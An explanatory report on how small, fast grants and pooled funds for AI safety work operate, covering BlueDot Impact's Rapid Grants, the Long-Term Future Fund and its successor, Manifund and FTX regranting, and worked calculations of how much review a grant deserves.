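# Small, fast grants and pooled funds for AI safety work

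## What small, fast grants are and why AI safety uses them

A small, fast grant is an award, usually below about $150,000, that a funder decides on within days or weeks. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, these grants pay for first research projects, training, events and tools, and many are for far less than $150,000. For example, a researcher might want to repeat a published safety experiment on a current commercial model. She has the code and her evenings free, and she wants to start this week, but she needs a few hundred dollars of API credits, a prepaid balance that the model's provider deducts from each time a program queries the model.

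BlueDot Impact, which began as a provider of AI safety courses, built a grant programme for people like her. Its *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offered course participants money for API credits or for renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, through a form that most could finish in under 15 minutes. According to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, the first 77 grants totalled just over $50,000, and most covered costs like these, typically a few hundred dollars. The maximum grant has since risen to $20,000, and BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* page gives an average of five days to a decision. The money arrives later, as a lump sum, after the grantee files a claim and BlueDot finishes its checks. The researcher can therefore probably get a decision this week, but she may have to wait longer for her credits. "Turnaround time" can mean the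 time to a decision or the time to payment, and funders' figures mix the two.

A fast grant can come from one rich person. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026 to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which aims to give applicants a first reply within 21 days. A pooled fund gathers money from several donors and allocates it through a shared process. EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds, argues that a lone donor mostly hears about projects that are easy to find, which tend to need the money least. A fund also spreads the cost of due diligence, payment and reporting over many grants, while a lone donor bears nearly all of it each time. EA Funds concedes that a well-connected donor who knows the field may find better opportunities than the fund would.

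### Who pays for work that anyone can use

Much of the work these grants fund produces results that people other than the funder and the grantee can use, such as a public benchmark (a standard set of test problems for AI systems) or an open software library. Suppose a benchmark costs $30,000 to build and ten laboratories would each gain $6,000 from having it. Together they would gain $60,000, twice the cost. But a laboratory that paid for it alone would lose $24,000, and each does best if another pays, because a public benchmark is free to use once it exists. So they all wait, and the benchmark may never be built. Economists call such things public goods because one person's use leaves just as much for others and the maker cannot easily exclude anyone.

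Donors aren't seeking private gain, but each has other good uses for the money and would be happy to see someone else fund a given project. *How to spend 100x more on safety*, a set of notes on funding, lists "funder chicken" among the pitfalls of grants, meaning roughly a standoff in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will go first.

Careful donors can make this worse because they care about counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another fund would have paid for the benchmark next month, a donor who pays today has only made it happen a month earlier and freed the other fund's money for something else. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, says that its donors are not excited about paying for what the field's largest foundation would have funded anyway. That rule is sensible for one donor, but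 it can leave donors waiting for each other if everybody follows it. Funders can avoid this by agreeing beforehand how to split the cost, which is the idea behind *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026.

On its *Career Transition Grants* page, BlueDot Impact asks applicants a milder version of the same question. It wants to know what the money would change, for instance whether they could start sooner or work full-time, but it doesn't require that the move be impossible without a grant.

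The public-good argument explains why shared work lacks funders, but not why grants should be small or fast. A government could fund the same work through ten-year contracts. The argument also fits some small grants badly, since a stipend for a career change benefits the recipient first, and everyone else only if the career goes well. The case for small, fast grants rests mostly on how large funders use their staff's time and what applicants do while they wait.

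### Why $25,000 is an awkward sum

Before paying, a careful funder reads the plan, calls referees and confirms that the recipient can legally take the money. If this takes $2,000 of staff time, it costs 0.1 percent of a $2 million grant but 8 percent of a $25,000 grant. Vetting a smaller grant costs only slightly less, because the questions are mostly the same.

The shortage of people who can investigate grants is a bigger problem than their wages. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest funder in the field, made 232 relevant grants worth $409 million in 2025, by Manifund's count, or about $1.8 million each. Giving the same sum in $25,000 grants would have taken more than 16,000 grants and about seventy times as many investigations. Most of the private money that donors hope to put into AI safety is already waiting on "a tiny number" of advisers, according to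 *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, though that is a recruiting post for Coefficient's own AI teams and so likely to stress the shortage. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes shorter investigations and faster decisions, but also bigger grants, with most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks made in 2026.

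Large funders therefore tend to have a minimum grant size, whether or not they state it. When Manifund introduced its 2025 grantmakers, it reported that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, rarely considered grants under $200,000. In *A qualitative case for LTFF*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, then the best-known funder for small applications, put most major funders' minimum in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the manager was asking for donations at the time. There are exceptions to these minimums. Coefficient's published grants go down to $12,000, and it also funds small grants through other organisations. In September 2026 it transferred its career-transition programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it.

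A small grant may not need as much scrutiny as a large one. A funder that misjudges a $600 request loses $600, so it can reasonably decide from a short form. The usual defence of deciding this way is hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few successes may make up for the rest. A fund that spends $1 million on forty grants of $25,000 can do well even if thirty-nine fail, as long as the other one starts an organisation worth several million dollars. EA Funds expects its own results to follow roughly this pattern, and tells donors who don't accept hits-based giving that they may have good reason to give elsewhere.

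Even with light review, a fund gets more good requests than it can pay for, so it needs a funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant. *We're building Grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round of rapid grants between $5,000 and $50,000. According to Manifund, the round drew 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received money. Dozens of projects that a reviewer liked presumably fell below the bar, and a second million dollars would have lowered it.

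Part of the difficulty is legal, because many funders can pay a charity more easily than a person, and a researcher working alone may have no institution to receive the money. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), a programme of the British government's AI institute, required a host organisation that could receive the funds, such as a university or a business. Elsewhere, a fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity, can receive and administer a grant for a person or project without charity status, as Manifund did for the grantmaking.ai round.

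### What waiting costs the applicant

EA Funds' main argument for making grants quickly is that people who cannot secure money in time may choose a PhD or a safe job that is possibly less useful, because they have bills to pay. Job offers and doctoral places have deadlines, so if an offer lapses in three weeks and the funder takes three months to reply, the delay has the same effect as a refusal. The problem is worst for people leaving a programme with a fixed end, such as MATS, which pairs technically trained newcomers with research mentors. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF*, usually more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort applied to the Long-Term Future Fund.

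Three months is not slow for ordinary philanthropy. The *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* quotes an experienced fundraiser's guess that traditional nonprofit funders take three to six months on average, which would make a two-month reply faster than most. Even two months may be too long for the applicant with the lapsing offer.

Speed may also matter because AI is progressing quickly. Richardson argues in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that this makes starting a project some months earlier worth a good deal. His example is Timaeus, a research organisation whose first, though not largest, funders were individual experts spending budgets from Manifund. Manifund believes the experts' public comments probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). That would be an example of follow-on funding, which is money a grantee later raises from other funders.

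The organisations making these arguments were raising money for fast grants at the time, and none of them reported how many applicants gave up and took the job. Some of those people may also have done useful safety work as PhD students. It seems close to certain that delay drives some people away, but it is unclear how many leave or how much good work is lost.

### From a few funders to many

Several kinds of funders support AI safety work. Large foundations such as Coefficient, and advisers such as Longview, direct most of the money and mostly seek out their own grantees. Application funds, such as BlueDot, the GTR fund and EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund, accept requests from anyone at any time. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who can each recommend grants on their own. SFF and Lightcone Commons organise rounds in which evaluators rank or value applications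 for wealthy donors. AI companies have pooled money through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and governments run their own research programmes. Manifund expects that it, BlueDot, GTR and the Transformative AI Fund will together give away about $33 million in 2026, compared with about $1 billion from Coefficient, some of which goes to the small funds as grants.

The whole AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The Long-Term Future Fund opened that year, and SFF followed in 2019. By January 2022, people were seriously discussing whether to close the Long-Term Future Fund and let another organisation take small applications all year round. Nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements still did not exist, according to *A qualitative case for LTFF*.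 Manifund and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund had started in 2023, and the British programme in May 2024, but none of them was quite as open to small applications all year round.

The field became crowded in 2026. BlueDot began making grants at scale, grantmaking.ai gave away its million, and Lightcone Commons took its first applications in July. EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund in August, and GTR launched in September.

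AI safety funders make small, fast grants partly because they expect money to be abundant soon. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. Organisations that can hire staff and run projects would then be scarce. Most of them start with a small grant, and a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens at all, so funders have to make small grants before they can make large ones. The usual case for small grants is that budgets are thin, but this one depends on a forecast, and a new organisation that counts on follow-on funding will be in trouble if the money comes late.

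### Five arrangements

Funders have tried several ways of approving grants quickly, which differ mainly in who can approve a grant and whether anyone reviews it before or after the money is sent. A fund's staff can review applications as they arrive. A regrantor can decide alone. The individuals who make SFF's early "Speculation Grants" also decide alone, but each grant is evaluated later in a slower round, and their budgets are adjusted based on the results. Applicants still have to submit a full application (SFF, 2025). Lightcone Commons lets funders choose which evaluators to trust and splits the cost of any project that several funders want.

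Company and government pools fit the definition only loosely. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published about a year after the fund called for proposals, lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million. These pools belong in the comparison because they pay for the same kind of shared work and some of their money comes from the beneficiaries.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Typical size | Stated turnaround |
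|---|---|---|---|
| Open application | The fund's own staff | BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants: up to $20,000, about $3,200 on average. Transformative AI Fund: usually under $150,000 | BlueDot: about 5 days to a decision. Transformative AI Fund: 6–8 weeks to a response, per Manifund |
| Regranting | One expert with a personal budget | $5,000–$50,000 at Manifund | Under a week from recommendation to payment, when needed |
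| Early grants judged later | One of about 40 "Speculators" at SFF | No stated range; each Speculator's budget is roughly $400,000–$500,000 | As little as one week from request to grant, with no fixed limit |
| Cost sharing | Funders, who may defer to evaluators | No set range on *Lightcone Commons* | First round: two months from deadline to recommendations, then up to two months to payment |
| Company and government pools | The programme, after reviewing proposals | Above $450,000 on average in the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 group | None stated; about a year from call to announcement |

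## Open application funds: from form to payment

Suppose the researcher who needed API credits has repeated her experiment and now wants about $40,000 to spend six months turning her code into an open library for testing AI models. BlueDot's Rapid Grants have a maximum of $20,000, so she applies to an open application fund that works the way the Long-Term Future Fund did. That fund's average grant was roughly the amount she needs.

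### What happens to an application

Filling in the form takes an applicant less than an hour, if it is like the one on EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, which covered requests from $1,000 to $500,000. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* recommends sending the same plan to several funders, as long as the applicant tells each funder about the others. It mentions one grantee whom two funders had approved for different amounts, and the funders agreed who would pay for what.

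A manager first rejects clearly unsuitable applications, a step the Long-Term Future Fund called desk rejection. The rest wait for a full review. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes this review at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team had also chosen grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. One manager, the principal investigator, writes an assessment of the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

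That threshold is the funding bar in practice. If three managers give the library 4, 3 and 1, its average is 2.67, which passes a bar of 2.5 but fails a bar of 3. A fund that runs short of money may raise its bar after she applies but before it decides. Scores below zero make sense because some projects could do harm, for instance by speeding up AI development or making a dangerous system look safe.

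Fund managers score applications mostly by judgement. One Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed in 2023 that the managers made explicit estimates for only 5 to 20 percent of grants. Another usually compared a request with an imaginary "breakeven" grant, one only just worth its cost. If the request cost three times as much, the manager asked whether three breakeven grants would do more good. Applications probably wait longest at the scoring stage, because several busy people have to find time for the same document.

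The managers also have to decide how much to grant. The Long-Term Future Fund often offered new and unproven grantees about 70 percent of what they would earn in industry. If the researcher could earn $115,000 a year in industry, 70 percent of that for six months is about $40,000.

An applicant can't count on the money as soon as a grant is approved. ARM Fund sends approved grants to reviewers who know charity law, and almost all of them pass. The difficult cases tend to be grants to individuals for open-ended work. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund liked a $60,000 proposal for independent study and some special projects, but it sent the proposal to a private donor because the public benefit of studying is sometimes hard to prove. The public benefit of an open library is easier to show. When the applicant is an organisation, a funder such as Longview Philanthropy looks into its governance,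 confirms its registration and asks about big changes ahead.

Legal checks can delay all applicants, even though nearly all pass them. In 2025 EA Funds stopped legal checks and payments from 1 June to 31 July while it moved to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that now runs it. Managers kept evaluating applications during this time. Applicants recommended by 1 June had until 10 June to complete their paperwork, and everyone else had to wait until August at the earliest. Someone accepted in mid-June may well have waited longer for payment than for the decision. After the pause, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*, the Long-Term Future Fund put registered charities first and asked individuals to allow extra time.

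Funders usually transfer the money after the grantee signs the paperwork. Some reimburse grantees instead, as BlueDot used to. Participants bought credits and submitted a claim, and BlueDot processed most claims within five working days. Reimbursement means the fund never pays for credits that nobody bought, but the grantee has to cover the expense until the claim is paid, which is manageable for $300 of credits but not for six months' rent.

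The last step is a report, which BlueDot wants kept short and submitted within 60 days of the end of the work. The Long-Term Future Fund published its own accounts of its grants but let grantees opt out. For the period from January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees did so, with grants totaling $1.41 million. The accounts also became shorter as the number of grants rose. Reports are easy for a busy fund to put off because nobody depends on them for income.

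### BlueDot's Rapid Grants

BlueDot Impact skips most of this process for its Rapid Grants. Applicants fill in a 15-minute form, and BlueDot looks for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant can make progress, and a clear use for the money.

The programme began as a way to cover course participants' expenses. In 2024 BlueDot usually did not pay for their time or for a new laptop, and each course had a deadline for claims. Under a later version of the rules, BlueDot expected most grants to be between £50 and £1,000, and applicants seeking amounts near the top of that range typically had to show promising early results.

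The first 77 grants averaged about $650. By then BlueDot had concluded that some of its best grants were not for computing, and its staff had sometimes suggested that people apply for funding for work they were already doing. It opened the programme to events and other kinds of project, raised the maximum to $10,000, and warned that it might call applicants who asked for more than $5,000. BlueDot's *Sitemap* (2026) lists that announcement under a headline ending "Now we want to triple that", which would have meant about $150,000 in total.

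By 23 November 2026, BlueDot Impact had awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 grants. The number of grants had grown about eighteenfold and the average grant about fivefold, to roughly $3,200. Part of the growth comes from looser rules. The maximum grant has since doubled, the money can cover living costs, and people who never took a BlueDot course can apply, although members of its community are more likely to succeed. The programme also funds biosecurity work, so some of the $4.3 million did not go to AI safety.

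BlueDot takes an average of five days to decide on an application, roughly the target it set when it had made only 77 grants. Keeping that pace at this volume is impressive, though some applicants may have waited much longer. The totals include only awards, so they don't show how many people BlueDot turned down.

The larger programmes are slower. The table takes its totals from BlueDot's *Grants* and divides them to get the averages.

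| Programme | Awarded by November 2026 | Average grant | Allowed range | Stated decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | $4.3M in 1,359 grants | $3,200 | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days |
| Career Transition Grants | $5.3M in 84 grants | $63,000 | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks |
| Media Grants (journalists, writers, creators) | $803,000 in 11 grants | $73,000 | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks |
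| Seed Grants (new projects and organisations) | $1.5M in 19 grants | $79,000 | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks |

Rapid Grants make up 92 percent of the awards and 36 percent of the money. For a career grant, BlueDot Impact may study a work sample, ask an expert or contact a referee, and it interviews selected applicants. Its policy is to ask for more information only when the answer could materially affect the decision. Much of the supervision comes after payment, when grantees send weekly updates and must return any remaining money if they find a full-time job before the grant ends. That kind of supervision would be impractical for 1,359 people with $3,200 each.

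### The Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on experts who made grants part-time. Most of them spent the bulk of their week on research, policy or running organisations, and the theory was that people who do this work are good judges of who else could do it. From 2017 the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of about $42,000.

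In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reviewed the previous half-year's grants, which totaled $2.1 million across 34 grantees. The fund accepted 54 percent of applications, excluding desk rejections. It gave $250,000 for a programmer to write a library of machine-learning methods designed to be safe and fair, despite concern that the professor in charge had little experience hiring or managing engineers. It also gave $4,800 to a recent physics graduate for three months' work on how suddenly AI might advance.

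The managers made some of these decisions quickly by relying on other people's judgement. Habryka had little information about one man who wanted $45,000 for an apprenticeship, but thought highly of the researcher who would be teaching him. He also did not look deeply into a $70,000 grant, because an Oxford institute would have paid for the same person's time if it could have. This approach saves a lot of time, but it favours applicants whom someone in the managers' circle already knows.

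Applications to the fund then grew from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Meanwhile, money became scarcer after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and its founders stopped giving. The fund raised its bar for grants at the end of that year. By its own scores, 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new bar. The fund was also trying to rely less on Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 45 percent of its money in 2022. That meant asking small donors for more just as the fund was running out of money.

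By 3 July 2023 the fund had $993,000 left and was spending about $1 million a month. It put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40 percent of the grants that were above its funding bar, and at least some of the applicants did not know. One had applied at the end of April, written twice over the next four months and heard nothing, and a manager apologised publicly. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, within the six weeks that the fund had promised. But a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, which an applicant deciding whether to turn down a job would want to know.

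The managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing the fund. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gave his reasons but stressed that his colleagues might not share all of them. He thought that handling many small requests goes best when someone does it full-time, but that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop the deep understanding that would improve decisions. He and the other managers also had other work they thought more useful, and many more funders had appeared since 2017.

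Legal constraints were also a factor. Some of the grants that Parikh was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or came close to political advocacy. These took up disproportionate time and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he noticed that he was adjusting what he would consider to suit the charity's limits. He thought this was a reasonable trade-off for the charity, but he no longer wanted to make it himself. The managers retired the fund's name because its record reflected their own judgement, and they did not think a new team should inherit its reputation.

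Parikh also doubts that hours of evaluation, which many people in the field want more of, are the main constraint on giving away billions of dollars well. He would put more effort into noticing important things that everyone has underrated. He may be right about billions, but for requests of $40,000, the fund's own history suggests that evaluation hours are the main constraint. Applications rose to two and a half times their earlier number, and some people stopped getting replies. Lack of money explains part of that silence, but telling an applicant that her grant is on hold takes somebody's time and almost no money.

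### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds built the replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, around full-time staff. Lowe Lundin, who had run AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, heads it, and Parikh advises it. When the fund opened in August 2026, EA Funds was still hiring a second grantmaker, so at first Lundin made up most of the full-time team that chose grants.

According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. The old fund made smaller grants too, including at least five below $10,000 in late 2021. BlueDot is now a more obvious place to apply for $5,000. The new fund also focuses more on starting things than on training individuals, in line with EA Funds' view that the field lacks organisations. It will consider existing organisations if they have a new project. Biosecurity and nuclear risk work qualifies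 only if it involves AI.

The new fund started with about $1 million, part of it from the old fund's remaining balance. That would pay for about 24 grants of the old fund's average size, or last one month at the old fund's spring 2023 rate of spending. EA Funds is asking donors for several times more. A full-time team won't help applicants much if the fund runs out of money before the team reaches their applications.

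At the launch, EA Funds declined to promise a response time and warned that the first months would be slower than usual. It promised quarterly reports with figures on its speed, the size and subject of its grants, and their impact, and asked people to judge the fund by those. The first report is due before the end of 2026, and none seems to have appeared by late November. There is a good argument that full-time staff will reply faster, but the fund has not yet published any figures to test it.

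### Two funds for donors in a hurry

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also pools money from several donors, to act quickly on opportunities in policy, technical research and the testing of AI systems. It has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Through Manifund it has given $4.6 million to 46 projects since 2024, an average of about $100,000 each. It also joins larger pools, and UK AISI lists it as a partner in the Alignment Project, an international research programme with £27 million to give.

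Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund was for smaller donors. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that 2,171 people gave it $1.5 million in 2025, or about $700 each, and that its grantmakers could act on urgent opportunities within days. The fund had granted a little over $3.5 million in four years, across AI, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Longview is now closing it. Longview's page *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. That choice is understandable, since a single wealthy client could give as much as the fund had granted.

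The two closures left careful small donors with few options. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for the public, had been sending money from its own catastrophic-risk fund only to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only a nuclear weapons policy fund was ready for evaluation. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. Donors can give to it before then, but without Giving What We Can's recommendation.

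### How much checking a grant deserves

A fund has to review the applications it refuses as well as the ones it accepts. If reviewing one application costs *c*, and the fund accepts a fraction *a* of those it reviews, each grant carries a review cost of *c* ÷ *a*. For a grant of size *G*, the share is:

review cost as a share of the grant = *c* ÷ (*a* × *G*)

If a review takes five hours and an hour costs $100, *c* is $500. With the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate of 54 percent from late 2021 as *a*, review costs $926 per grant. The table's second row keeps the same review cost but uses the much lower acceptance rate of the grantmaking.ai round. In the third row, a review takes only half an hour.

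| Assumed review per application | Acceptance rate | $3,000 grant | $40,000 grant | $1M grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours, $500 | 54% | 31% | 2.3% | 0.09% |
| 5 hours, $500 | 5.7% | 293% | 22% | 0.9% |
| 30 minutes, $50 | 54% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Five hours of review is reasonable for the researcher's $40,000 library but excessive for $3,000 of credits, especially if the fund turns most people away. It would then spend nearly three dollars on review for every dollar it gave out. A fund willing to spend 2.3 percent on review, as in the first row, could spend 125 hours on each request for $1 million but only about 22 minutes on each request for $3,000, which is not much longer than BlueDot's applicants spend on the form.

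A low percentage doesn't mean that more review is worthwhile, though. Suppose a fund is about to say yes and wonders whether to spend one more hour, perhaps on a call. The hour is worth it if:

*p* × *s* × *G* > *w* + *d* × *G*

Here *p* is the chance that the hour changes the decision from yes to no, and *s* is the fraction of the grant's value that the fund saves when it does. The hour costs *w* in staff time, and *d* is the fraction of the grant's value lost while waiting for the call. The assumed values are 5 percent for *p*, one half for *s*, $100 for *w*, and 1 percent for *d*, which is the loss from the week it takes to arrange the call.

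| | $3,000 grant | $40,000 grant | $1M grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from the extra hour | $75 | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Staff time | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Loss from a week's delay at 1% | $30 | $400 | $10,000 |
| Net gain | −$55 | $500 | $14,900 |
| Net gain if the week loses 3% instead | −$115 | −$300 | −$5,100 |

On these assumptions, the extra hour is worth spending on grants above about $6,700, or above $4,000 if it causes no delay. BlueDot warned that it might call people who wanted more than $5,000. That threshold falls between the two figures, partly by luck, since all the inputs are assumed.

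In the last row, where a week's delay loses 3 percent of the grant's value, the call is a mistake even for a $1 million grant. The staff time is trivial for a grant that large, but the loss from waiting grows with the grant just as the saving does. For an applicant whose job offer lapses that week, the loss could be nearly the whole value of the grant.

Whether to spend longer on an application then depends on how often another hour changes the decision, and there isn't much evidence on that. SoGive, a charity that advises donors, ran a grant round with an application form copied from EA Funds and found that a video call didn't change its evaluations much. It planned a lighter process for the next round, although it thought its feedback had helped some applicants improve their plans. GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities, used to let some senior staff make small grants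 without much evaluation. In February 2026 it replaced that arrangement by giving the leaders of its research subteams more authority to approve any grant under $1 million. Removing a layer of approval can save time without making the evaluation less careful.

Some small requests deserve a careful review. If an extra hour of review has a 5 percent chance of uncovering a project likely to do $20,000 worth of harm, that hour is worth $1,000, even when the applicant wants only $600. The size of a request is a poor guide to this kind of risk, so a fund with a very short form still needs a way to flag the occasional worrying application and spend more time on it.

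Half of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants waited 29 days or more for a reply. For ordinary requests, review probably takes up only a small part of the wait. If applications mostly sat in a queue, full-time staff could reply much sooner without reviewing them less thoroughly.

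## Regranting: giving individual experts a budget

A fund with a long queue of applications can hire more staff, or it can give budgets to regrantors outside the fund so that applications don't have to wait for several busy people to read them. Regrantors usually keep their regular jobs, and many are AI safety researchers.

### From donor to grantee

Suppose a donor has $100,000 for AI safety but doesn't know the field well enough to choose projects. He gives it to Manifund, along with about $5,000 towards its operating costs. He can name a regrantor he trusts, or let Manifund choose one.

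The researcher who wants $40,000 for her open library might post a proposal on Manifund's website, either on her own or because a regrantor who has worked with her suggested it. A regrantor commits $25,000 and explains why in a public comment, and another regrantor who reads the comment may add the remaining $15,000. Manifund publishes the names, the project description, the amounts and the reasons. Its staff check that the grant is legal, since a US charity can't pay for a political campaign, for example. They can veto any grant, but they strongly defer to the regrantor. If the researcher needs the money quickly, it can reach her bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant.

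Similarly, three regrantors gave a total of about $18,000 in July and August 2025 to TransformerLens, an open library for studying what goes on inside language models. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists these and all other grants in the programme.

Regrantors can also approach people who haven't asked for money and might never apply to a fund. In 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker found that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for the modest support his research needed. According to Manifund (2026), Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could do the research instead of applying for jobs.

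### The FTX Future Fund's experiment

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, tried regranting on a far larger scale in 2022. According to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, so it wanted people with ideas it was likely to miss. It invited 21 regrantors in February, with budgets that would expire after six months.

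By April the fund had more than 100 regrantors and had set aside over $100 million for them, in budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It paid them for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself. Its staff screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. One regrantor recommended a grant for Braden Leach, a law student with an offer pending from a law firm, to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he took the biosecurity work instead of the law firm job.

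The Future Fund's staff said in a June 2022 update that regranting was the approach they were most excited about. They wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects. Yet they would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantors. If both impressions are right, regrantors helped mainly by finding projects, and less by judging them differently from the staff. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the fund's open call, not counting the regrantors' own hours. The open call drew more than 1,700 applications and funded 4 percent of them.

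More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their whole budget and received more. The people who ran the programme reported all of this only a few months after it began. They planned a more systematic review for October, and FTX collapsed in November.

### What the collapse meant for grantees and donors

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) said that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Grantees still waiting for payment therefore had little assurance of receiving it, even if their grants had been approved within 72 hours.

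Grantees who had already received their money might have to return it. After a bankruptcy, a court can sometimes order people to return payments the company made beforehand, so that its creditors get a share. An American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) summary of a Reuters report describes researchers at top universities who never received what the fund had promised them, and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from both groups if they worked in its areas, but told them not to assume it would fund them.

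Open Philanthropy had no money of its own in FTX, but it wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it expected to raise its funding bar if FTX's giving stopped, because it would have many more projects to choose from. The collapse therefore also hurt applicants who had never dealt with FTX, and other donors had far more requests to consider.

The Future Fund spread its decisions across more than 100 people, but all their grants depended on one fortune. A pool with several donors is safer in this respect, provided it collects the money before regrantors promise it to anyone.

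### Manifund's yearly programmes

Austin Chen, formerly of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, founded Manifund in 2023. Manifold had received a $1 million investment through the Future Fund's regranting programme. According to *What we're funding (week 1)*, 15 people applied for budgets in the first week of Manifund's own programme and Manifund took on two of them, but it was less happy with the number and total value of the grants so far.

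Manifund has run AI safety regranting every year since then, with budgets that Richardson puts at $50,000 to $400,000 per person. When it introduced its 2025 programme, Manifund (2025) had raised $2.25 million and named ten regrantors, including researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Each had a budget of at least $100,000, mainly for early grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund looked for people with good judgement who could spend five or more hours a month on the work and whose jobs exposed them to promising projects. It mostly avoided people who already made grants elsewhere, since they could probably fund their best ideas anyway.

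In the end, 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million. The table compares Manifund's programme with the Future Fund's first few months. The breakdown of Manifund's grants by size comes from adding up the entries in its list.

| | Future Fund, to mid-June 2022 | Manifund's 2025 programme, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | More than 100 | 13 |
| Money set aside | More than $100M | $2.1M |
| Granted | About $31M in 168 grants | $2.0M in 146 grants |
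| Average grant | About $185,000 | About $14,000 |
| Grants under $50,000 | 110, with about 6% of the money | 136, with about 57% of the money |
| Stated speed | Usually 72 hours to approval | Under a week to payment, when needed |
| Names of regrantors | Kept private at launch | Public |

Both programmes made many small grants, but 11 grants of $500,000 or more took up most of the money in the Future Fund's programme. Manifund's budgets are too small for grants of that size. Half of its 146 grants were for roughly $6,500 or less, and 54 were below $5,000, the bottom of the range it advertised. Ryan Kidd, who runs the mentoring programme MATS, made 38 of the 146, including one of $600 to help someone present a poster in Tokyo. Three of the ten people Manifund named at the start don't appear in the list of grants, and the list doesn't show why.

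Two of the three largest sums went to better-known organisations. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how the world should handle superintelligent AI, and four gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. The other was $150,000 from Joel Becker to Lyptus Research, an early-stage safety group in Sydney, which better fits Manifund's advice to prefer organisations that other funders might overlook. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, and wrote that this wasn't the kind of work he had meant to fund. Two of the other Lightcone regrantors argued that it struggles to get money from the usual funders, so it may still have been a reasonable choice. But grants like Hobbhahn's suggest that some regrantors run out of obscure projects, or time to look for them, before they have spent their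 budgets.

### The 2026 programme

For 2026, Manifund sought at least $2 million, which would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each, with more for those who chose well. With its target of $5 million, it could start 15 proven regrantors at $200,000 and another 20 at $50,000. Those starting budgets total $4 million, which would leave money for top-ups. Manifund asked donors to contribute 5 percent to its operating budget.

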